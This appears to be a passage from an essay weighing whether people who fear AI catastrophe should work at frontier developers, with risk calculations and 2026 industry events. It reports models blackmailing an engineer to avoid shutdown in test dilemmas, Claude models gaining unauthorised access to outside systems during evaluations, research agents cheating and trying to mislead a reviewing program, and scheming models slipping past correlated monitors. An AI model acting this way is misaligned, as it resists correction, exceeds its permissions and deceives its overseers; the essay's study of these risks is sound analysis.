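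Suppose the job B is offered would also let her gather evidence that persuades governments to slow AI development, and that this cuts the chance of catastrophe by 3 per million in halt-needed worlds. Her net reduction becomes 0.1 × 8 + 0.6 × (3 − 2) = 1.4 per million. The job is now useful rather than harmful, though still worse than the campaign. For someone with B's views, most of the case for working inside a company therefore depends on whether insiders can help bring about a slowdown.

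Even in worlds where B's research would be useless, the acceleration that comes with it can still do damage. B might overlook this if she misapplied the advice in an essay about AI risk. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends acting on whatever real chances of success remain, as a card player with a losing hand plays for the "outs", the cards that could still win it. This is reasonable advice about where to look for useful work, and the essay includes governance strategies that buy time among the possible outs. But B might use it to reason that only the winnable worlds matter, since research is hopeless in the others, and take the original job because it does 10 units of good and 2 of harm in winnable worlds. A card player can reason this way because playing for the lucky card loses her nothing extra in the games where it never comes. B would be leaving out the harm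 the job does in halt-needed worlds, which she thinks are six times as likely as winnable ones.

### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality s − a > b has no term for duties. Someone could accept every number above and still turn the job down because she thinks it wrong to help impose a 10% risk of death on eight billion people who never agreed to it, even if her own work made the risk slightly smaller.

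The calculation also treats s and a as known, but a researcher may not be sure which is larger. Suppose she thinks there is a 55% chance that the job lowers the risk by 10 per million and a 45% chance that it raises it by 10. In expectation the job lowers the risk by 1 per million, but if she thought the two outcomes equally likely, the expected effect would be zero. The people who take such jobs are also selected for believing that the jobs help. If a type of job has no effect on the risk, and a hundred candidates estimate its effect with errors that are equally likely in either direction, about fifty will conclude that it helps, and those fifty will tend to apply. Each of them should suspect that she is in that group partly because she overestimated the benefit, and lower her estimate accordingly.

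Finally, the comparison considers one person's decision, but many people face the same choice and the same arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how individual incentives can push engineers towards collectively destroying the world. If ten thousand engineers each raise the risk by 2 per million, and the effects add up, together they raise it by two percentage points, though each could be right that his own effect is tiny. Similarly, if one safety researcher refuses a job, the company can probably find another, but if hundreds refuse for the same reason, it may have to change its plans or carry on with fewer people who understand the danger. The effect of the group's decision could therefore differ from the sum of the individual effects, and could even have the opposite sign. Hubinger and Carlsmith published their reasons for joining Anthropic, so each could expect some readers to follow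 him, and the effect of his choice includes what those readers do.

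## The claim that safety research inside lowers the risk

Marks, Hubinger and Carlsmith all took or kept their jobs partly because they think that s, the amount by which a researcher's work lowers the risk, is large enough to matter. Nobody can observe s directly. But a piece of research has to get through several steps before it justifies the job, and we can check each of them:

- The research addresses the danger that the researcher actually fears.
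- She can do it better inside a frontier developer than outside.
- Her employer or its rivals use the results.
- The results arrive before anyone builds the systems that make them necessary.

The benefit of a researcher's safety work at the developer, s, is close to zero if the work addresses the wrong danger, goes unused or comes too late, however good it is. If she could do the same work equally well outside the company, the benefit of her best alternative, b, is as large as s.

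Moderate doubts about each step add up to a big doubt about the whole. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a project would lower the risk by 40 per million if everything went right. The researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that it addresses the right danger, a 60% chance that her company uses it if it does, and a 50% chance that this happens in time. Then

s = 40 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6 per million.

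If she did the same research at a university, and companies had only a 20% chance of using it, b would be 40 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2 per million. The job would be the better choice as long as the harm from her presence at the company was less than 4 per million.

### Carlsmith and Claude's spec

Carlsmith acknowledges that the weakest step in his case is whether a better spec addresses the danger he fears most. He gives two versions of the objection. The first is that it's easy to write a rule against killing everyone or taking over the world, and hard to build an AI that obeys any rules at all. The second is that writing a safe spec is also hard, because a very capable system may find disastrous ways to comply with it, but developers are on course to fail at making AI obey before that matters, so the effort should go there. He gives both some weight and has more sympathy for the first.

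Only some of his six reasons for going ahead answer this objection. The King Midas problem does, because it makes obedient models part of the danger. His points that the ground between obedience and defiance is ambiguous, and that a spec's content may affect whether models obey it, also answer it. If he is right about those, the objection relies on too sharp a distinction. Misuse by people who seek power is a real danger, but a different one. His being well placed to do the work shows that he would do it well, but not that the work is needed.

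Even if the objection is mostly right, he could still have plenty to do. Suppose the risk from misalignment is 10% and nine-tenths of it comes from models that disobey their spec. The remaining tenth is one percentage point, or 10,000 per million. If his work removed a thousandth of that, s would be 10 per million. Removing a thousandth of the disobedience problem would reduce the risk by 90 per million, so for his work on specs to do as much good, he would have to be about nine times as effective at improving specs as at making models obey them. That isn't absurd for a philosopher who has spent years writing about AI motivation.

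The next two steps are easier for him. Anthropic decides what goes into Claude's spec, so an outsider can only publish suggestions and hope the company adopts them. Anthropic recruited him to help design the spec. Whether rivals would copy a better spec is unknown.

Timing worries him much more. He writes that designing the character of superhuman agents "is not something that we are ready to do". He also sees safety research and capability restraint as complements, because many forms of restraint give safety research more time. His work on the spec could therefore depend on a slowdown that others have to bring about.

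### Research without a plan

Marks and Hubinger admit that no method robustly aligns AI systems and that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which Hubinger adapted in 2025 from an internal Anthropic document, he also calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He worries about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, as quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He has also written that he wouldn't expect the field to fail if solving alignment only required training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. So research that makes today's Claude behave better addresses the danger he fears only if the methods carry over to much more capable systems, or if researchers learn from it how those methods would fail.

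Since nobody has a plan, an extra researcher could be very valuable or nearly useless. Suppose a thousand researchers have five years before superintelligence arrives. They can do 5,000 researcher-years of work, and one more person adds 5. If the work needed is equally likely to be any amount up to 10,000 researcher-years, they have a 50% chance of finishing, and the extra person raises it by 5 in 10,000. If it is equally likely to be any amount up to 10 million researcher-years, they have a 1 in 2,000 chance, and the extra person raises it by 5 in 10 million. The extra person therefore raises the chance of finishing a thousand times more in the first case than in the second, though nobody has a plan in either.

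We could tell these cases apart by looking at what happens to fixes as models get stronger. It would be encouraging if fixes kept working on each new generation and researchers usually found failures in the laboratory before they happened in use. If each generation instead failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, the remaining work would look much larger.

One of Hubinger's specialities, research on "model organisms", is designed to produce this sort of evidence. Researchers deliberately create AI systems that misbehave in a known way, then check whether their methods can detect or remove the problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him calling model organisms "a testing ground for iteration".

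The evidence so far is mixed. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic's researchers assessed for alignment during training, which outsiders could hardly have done without the company's help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment found "agentic misalignment" among other problems. In fictional dilemmas, models from several developers sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Marks and Hubinger worked on the follow-up. Blockchain.News, a trade site and not an ideal source for this, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 and later models get near-perfect scores on Anthropic's automated tests for such behaviour, and that the gains survived further reinforcement learning (training by reward). For this failure, then, insiders found a problem, their employer used the fix, and the fix held for at least the next few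 models.

But Claude models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents. Anthropic found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations, and disclosed them in July 2026. Its staff later found a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Hacking was part of the exercise in these evaluations, which makes the incidents less alarming than unprompted blackmail. Still, near-perfect scores on one set of tests didn't mean that the models would stay within bounds elsewhere.

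The trend over time looks worse. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky co-wrote the report, and Hubinger and the independent evaluator METR reviewed it. By August 2026 Anthropic still called the risks it assessed low, but was "less confident" than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks models are improving faster than people's ability to control them, NDTV reports. If he's right, safety research will fall behind even if it keeps solving problems at a steady rate.

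### Having AIs align their successors

This is why Marks's description of the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", matters. If AI systems speed up AI development, perhaps they can speed up alignment research too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets out how this might work. Developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, and check that the agents aren't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Those agents help people align the next, slightly more capable generation and assess whether it is safe. That generation then helps with the one after it, and people hand over more of the research each time.

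The scheme works only if every handover goes well. If each one had a 95% chance of success, and later generations couldn't repair an earlier mistake, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Karnofsky finds the approach fairly promising. In his interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he describes a period in which AI systems are roughly as capable as people, perhaps somewhat misaligned, and still willing to do useful work under fairly simple precautions. Even a few months of such work could yield "millions of person-years" of research. Eight million copies working for three months would do two million person-years of work, far more than today's field can do.

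There is now some direct evidence on whether AI systems can do safety research. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that autonomous agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Such methods are usually scored by the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97% after five days, and human researchers scored 23% after seven, according to a news report on the study (Jengar, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*).

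A broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is reading). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, train a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and submit the model to a separate evaluator. Another copy of Claude checked the code first and rejected methods that used test data or imitated a stronger model. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about an additional benchmark the researchers held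 back.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also outperformed the untrained model on the held-back benchmark. The methods still worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times the size.

Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents, because the people had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with a human average of 20%. It also says that Claude's best method did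 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human closed around two-thirds of the gap in a single try.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to Marks's plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one reached an alignment score of 65% with only around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after the full process, scores 72%. The result is striking, but it has some large qualifications. Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and that audit covered only the ten chosen failures. The two models also scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the model being aligned was barely more capable than the one aligning it.

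A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

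The study partly supports the case for working inside a frontier developer. It shows that research of this kind can be fast and cheap, and Anthropic released the software, so rivals could use it. But most of the work used small open models, so a university with a modest budget and access to Claude could have done it. Only the experiment on the unreleased version of Opus 4.8 clearly needed an insider.

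The study also mostly covers failures that researchers already know how to measure, which seem to be the ones Hubinger fears least. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that new or rare failures have no benchmark for an agent to improve on, and that some may appear only in tasks that last for days, where every experiment is slow. They expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. A version of the paper on Anthropic's research blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which is bolder than the paper's own title and fits the evidence less well.

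Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, focus on what the benchmarks don't measure. Someone has to decide whether good test results mean a model is safe in situations too dangerous to test. People are bad at such judgements and may not notice when an AI system gets them wrong. Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. The plan could therefore fail even if no AI system sabotages it, because everyone would sincerely believe that a dangerous model was safe.

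Three hypothetical tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a scheming model, illustrate their point about correlated evidence. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they share one blind spot and always fail together, the chance is 10%, a hundred times higher. Copies of one AI system share their training and many of their mistakes, so Karnofsky's millions of person-years could amount to far fewer person-years of independent checking. Anthropic's own researchers found a related problem in teams of AI agents, whose solutions were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

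These results change the argument for taking a safety job. Agents are becoming good at the well-defined projects that made Karnofsky optimistic in 2025. They cost about $4 an hour in the August study, while Chen and colleagues paid their human participants $150 an hour. A new researcher who plans to spend her time improving benchmark scores should probably expect her s to shrink quickly. She has a better case if she works on deciding what to measure, or on whether favourable evidence justifies trusting the next model. That work is harder to evaluate, so she will also find it harder to know whether she is helping.

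### Whether safety measures spread

If Anthropic makes only its own models safer, a rival can still cause the catastrophe. Karnofsky answers that cheap safety measures spread, and he compares this to Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners it funded asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and many agreed quickly because the change cost little and protests were bad publicity. Karnofsky puts adherence at about 50%, or perhaps more, and still considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. He accepts that such measures only make a bad situation better, and thinks that making the risk from AI low would also require government policy.

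The analogy misses that a hen in a cage-free barn benefits even if the farm next door keeps its cages, while one careless developer of superintelligence might be enough to kill everyone. Adoption by half the industry could therefore bring much less than half the benefit of full adoption. Karnofsky replies that partial adoption still helps, because the AI systems of several responsible companies could detect and counter a rogue system. That works only if those companies' systems are trustworthy and the rogue system isn't far ahead of them.

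The most visible candidate for a safety measure that has spread in this way is the published safety framework, like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It doesn't establish who caused the spread, and governments contributed to it, since sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. It is also easier for a company to copy a framework than to achieve the safety it describes. The same report cites research finding that even leading firms often lack a system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents.

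A clearer case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, developed the method in 2017 to get AI systems to do what people want, and most of the industry later adopted it. Chen and colleagues report that Meta, for instance, used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. So safety methods from inside frontier developers can reach rivals. But RLHF spread because it made chatbots much better products, and even with the method widely adopted, Marks says that nothing robustly aligns AI systems.

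### Whether safety work helps companies scale

Critics of safety jobs use RLHF as an example too. They argue that safety methods make products easier to sell, and that the revenue pays for larger and more dangerous models. It's hard to deny that this happened with RLHF. The best reply is that companies had a strong commercial reason to develop something like it anyway, so the researchers who got there first account for only part of the speedup. This is fair, but by the same reasoning, a safety researcher who makes a company's models more obedient lowers the risk by less than she thinks if the company would soon have done it anyway to sell them. She would do better to choose work that brings in little money, such as model organisms or reports on how the company's own models might cause a catastrophe.

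Another worry is that safety findings feed directly into capability research. In the August study, for example, agents propose a training method, test it and improve it. Someone who replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of coding or science would have a tool for making models more capable. This risk is significant because Hubinger's main fear is AI that improves AI. Anthropic's defence is that AI is already beginning to build itself and safety research has to keep pace. Capability teams probably have similar tools, in which case the safety version adds little to their speed. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been "overly purist" about such risks, though he grants that there are arguments on both sides. The defence is stronger for running the study than for releasing the software, because the release helps groups that didn't already have such a tool.

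The last objection is that a respected safety team makes further scaling look responsible and helps the company recruit people to do it. For example, Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety and worked there on pretraining, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*. Karnofsky would count part of this as a benefit, because he wants responsible companies to have an advantage in recruiting so that rivals feel pressure to improve. Coxon had also come from OpenAI, and moving a capability researcher from one developer to another probably changed the industry's overall speed very little. The objection is stronger for talented people who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry.

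Safety staff can also reassure the public when they shouldn't. Carlsmith worried that his move would signal more trust in Anthropic than he feels, and he wrote his post partly to prevent that. Hubinger and Marks have gone further in public. A company can't easily use its safety team as an excuse for building superintelligence when the team's senior members say that the technology could kill everyone and that they don't know how to align it. A safety researcher who keeps such views private makes her employer look just as respectable without warning the public.

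## The claim that someone less careful would build it anyway

Safety research at a frontier AI developer reduces a danger that the developer is helping to create. Pessimists who work there therefore have to explain why the company should build frontier systems at all, and they usually answer that someone else would if it didn't.

The strongest version of the argument starts from the premise that several companies in the United States and China are trying to build increasingly capable AI, and none of them can stop the others by quitting. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it matters a lot who does, because a developer that tests its models thoroughly, protects them from theft and holds one back when the results look bad is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one that won't. But a developer's caution can only affect the outcome if its models are among the most capable, so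 people who fear the technology have a reason to build it.

People can argue that someone less careful would build superintelligence anyway without thinking it is worth the risk. Carlsmith thinks the direct benefits don't currently justify building it, and that only the prospect of someone else building it could. He suspects that even an entirely selfish person would do better to wait a few years for safer methods, and he warns that people can easily abuse the argument about rivals when they just want to be involved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) puts more weight on the benefits, but he also wrote that not building the technology could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

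This argument is mainly about whether the employer should exist, and justifying a particular job there takes a further argument. Even if Anthropic makes the world safer by existing, one of its engineers might add more to its speed than to its caution. The argument also doesn't justify working for the less careful company.

### When taking part lowers the risk

Let r_c be the risk of catastrophe if the more careful developer leads when someone builds superintelligence, and r_u the risk if a less careful one leads. Suppose the careful developer would have a chance q of leading if it held back (zero, if holding back means closing down). Competing in earnest raises that chance by x. It also intensifies the race, which leaves everyone less time for safety work and so raises the risk by y whoever leads. Then

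risk if it holds back = q × r_c + (1 − q) × r_u

risk if it competes = (q + x) × r_c + (1 − q − x) × r_u + y

and competing lowers the risk only when

x × (r_u − r_c) > y.

If r_u is 40%, r_c is 30% and x is 0.3, the gain from competing is 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points, so the developer does good overall as long as it adds less than 3 points of risk by speeding up the race. If r_c is 38% instead, the gain is only 0.6 points, and the developer makes things worse overall if it adds more risk than that.

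| Gap between r_u and r_c | x = 0.1 | x = 0.3 | x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.0 point | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 points | 0.2 points | 0.6 points | 1.0 point |

Nobody has measured y, but we can roughly gauge it in terms of time. Amodei believes that slowing down by "even an extra year or two", and using that time for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Suppose each extra year reduces the risk by 5 points (an invented figure, perhaps lower than he would choose). The careful developer's participation would then cancel out the 3-point gain if it brought superintelligence forward by about seven months, and the 0.6-point gain if it did so by about six weeks.

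### How much care is worth when nobody knows how to align superintelligence

Many pessimists have reason to think that a careful developer is only slightly less likely than a careless one to cause a catastrophe. Hubinger and Carlsmith, for instance, both think Anthropic has no adequate plan for aligning superintelligence, and even a very conscientious company can fail at a task nobody understands. So the more convinced a pessimist is that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, the less the argument about careless rivals justifies her employer.

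A high risk estimate doesn't have this effect by itself. Someone who puts r_u at 60% and r_c at 30% is very worried, but she thinks careful work halves the danger, so she has an excellent reason to want the careful developer in front. She would have much less reason if she put them at 60% and 58%, because careful work would then barely reduce the danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and says of the risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small". The newsletter writer Zvi replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Zvi thinks that even Anthropic's best practice is badly inadequate. They disagree about how much a careful developer can reduce the risk, so a safety researcher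 who agrees with Zvi can't simply adopt Amodei's reason for competing.

A careful developer that can't align superintelligence could still decline to build it and use its lead to wait. This is probably the best reason for a pessimist to believe in a large gap. But Amodei thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). At 5 points a year, a three-month wait is worth 1.25 points, and then a rival goes ahead.

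The developer also has to be willing to wait. Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise frontier developers, criticises Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Zvi reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise has some value, but it depends on the company recognising the danger in time, and the evidence may well be ambiguous.

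Amodei has another argument for competing, which he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible, and rivals then copy them to keep their recruits and customers. In terms of the inequality, Anthropic's example lowers r_u. Amodei explicitly says that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

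Still, copying can't make a rival safer than the company it copies. If every rival adopted all of Anthropic's practices, r_u would fall only to r_c. The benefits of leading and of being imitated therefore can't add up to more than the original gap. If the gap is 2 points, Anthropic could lower the risk by at most 2 points through both, before subtracting the harm from a faster race. To do better, it would have to find safer methods or give everyone more time.

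The estimate of r_u also depends on which rival the pessimist has in mind. Amodei emphasises authoritarian states. But if Chinese models are six months or more behind, closing Anthropic would probably leave OpenAI or Google in front, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the most pivotal. Someone deciding whether Anthropic should exist should therefore compare it first with OpenAI and Google. Rule by whichever government controls superintelligence might be terrible, but it's a different danger from a system that nobody controls, and a pessimist who worries mainly about the second should count them separately.

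Every developer can also make this argument. Suppose three companies each believe that the risk is 30% if they lead and 40% if a rival does, and each expects that competing will remove 3 points of risk and add 1. If they are in fact equally careless, the risk is 40% whoever leads, so their competing removes none of it and together they add 3 points.

### The prisoner's dilemma

If developers race only because the others do, they might all do better by agreeing to stop. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Some decision theorists think a person in this dilemma should follow the policy she would want everyone who reasons like her to follow, because their choices will tend to match hers. On that view, perhaps Anthropic should drop out, since it would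 want every developer to do so.

Carlsmith answers this in a footnote. Some developers in the race, and some that might join it, profess beliefs and intentions which suggest that they would charge ahead even if everyone else agreed to stop. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic would be using, so its restraint wouldn't go along with theirs. He concludes that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally. (He does think there may come a time when it should leave the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.)

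I think this answer works against the argument for one developer shutting down on its own, but the game looks different for a developer whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe.

A careful developer with one rival might see the total risk this way. The invented figures match the first example, with y set at 1 point, and add a 10% risk if both developers hold back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
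|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer holds back** | 10% | 40% |
| **Careful developer races** | 30% | 38% |

In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better in both columns. Here it is better only if the rival races. If the rival holds back, racing alone triples the risk. The careful developer's problem is therefore mostly one of trust, and its choice should depend on p, the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is better when

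10p + 40(1 − p) < 30p + 38(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A developer with these beliefs should hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably race, because it has so much to gain from mutual restraint and so little to gain from racing.

More rivals can change the answer. If each of four rivals has an independent 50% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is about 6%. If a single racer is enough to spoil the effort, the careful developer should then race. One rival that is certain to race reduces the chance to zero, which is Carlsmith's point. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that visible restraint persuades others to follow. Karnofsky has said that if he ran a company with a model that might be dangerous, his decision to pause would depend largely on whether the world would take the announcement as a credible warning, or laugh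 and continue the race.

### What the rivals said in 2026

Carlsmith published his footnote in November 2025, and events the following year gave some evidence about who would race regardless. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

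Anthropic committed itself only to letting in outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that letting outsiders watch a company is not the same as slowing it down. The steps that would slow development all depended on others. For example, the US government would have to exempt competitors from antitrust law so that they could talk to each other. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

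Amodei's competitors were more supportive than one might have expected. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model from customers does little about Amodei's main worry, since the company can still use it to build the next one.

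Governments were less receptive to the proposal. Alberto reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. But Zvi reports in *AI #188* that a White House accord later in September allowed American developers to meet and agree on safety standards.

OpenAI's later actions are better evidence than the friendly replies. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost". In November it published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which gives figures that developers normally keep private. These are the company's scores for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The logarithm of the score had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Pachocki proposed that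 developers commit to staying above certain perplexity levels until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, welcomed OpenAI's perplexity proposal and gave a score of 0.819 for one of his own models, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). This is a small example of a rival reciprocating, but it isn't an agreement. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had accepted the limits, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Suleyman also says that different developers' scores aren't directly comparable, which would make a common limit hard to enforce.

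On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They also complained of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. This is the position of a developer in the table above that would hold back if it trusted its rivals. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

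Other evidence suggests that some developers would keep building. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while other developers were talking about pacing. On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, Anthropic would also refuse to stop even if everyone else agreed to, at least while it believes it can build AI safely.

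Carlsmith's footnote still gives Anthropic a decent reason not to close down by itself, but much less reason to go at full speed. Two leading developers have each accepted some delay without a binding promise from the other, which is evidence against the claim that nobody would ever slow down. So far, though, they have only shown willingness to go somewhat slower, and there is little evidence that they would accept the long halt that some pessimists think the world needs.

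### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Applying the inequality requires an estimate of y, and former insiders have begun to argue that y is large. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* on 26 November 2026. In it, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the company's good intentions helped make it faster. He reasons that if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety to stay there.

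He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He thinks Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by helping Chinese developers who train their models on Claude's outputs (known as distillation), and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI.

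The claim that the company is pushing the frontier forward is the easiest to support, because Amodei's own defence of the company mentions a "several-month model lead". Calvin also complains about its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its in-house chip team, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and predate his call for pacing. That may clear him of hypocrisy, but the company's actions could still have sped up the race.

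If distillation helps Chinese developers much, it also weakens the argument about China, because each advance at Anthropic would help them advance too. Amodei says that Anthropic is cracking down on distillation and refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, at a significant cost in revenue. The pressure on OpenAI and Google is harder to assess. They would have competed with each other anyway, so Anthropic is responsible only for the extra pressure, and nobody can observe how hard they would have competed without Anthropic.

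Carlsmith has tried to imagine a world without Anthropic, and feels worse about it than about this one. He adds that it's important to ask what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or just faster. If they had worked on safety at universities, the race might have been slower, and useful research might have suffered only somewhat.

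Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Zarkesh directly. The closest reply is Amodei's essay of 30 November, in which he concedes part of the charge. He writes that leading gives the company more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He admits many mistakes but says the track record validates the strategy overall. His main evidence is a list of sacrifices the company has made. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

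Such sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic is more careful than it would be if it only wanted money, and so that r_c is lower than it might be. They are weaker evidence that y is small, because holding back a release for four months reduces the commercial pressure on rivals and gives them less to copy, but the developer can keep using the model internally.

The delay that Amodei announced in the same essay bears more directly on speed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. At the invented rate of 5 points a year, a six-week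 slowdown across the whole industry would be worth about 0.6 points. It would be worth much less if rivals carried on as before.

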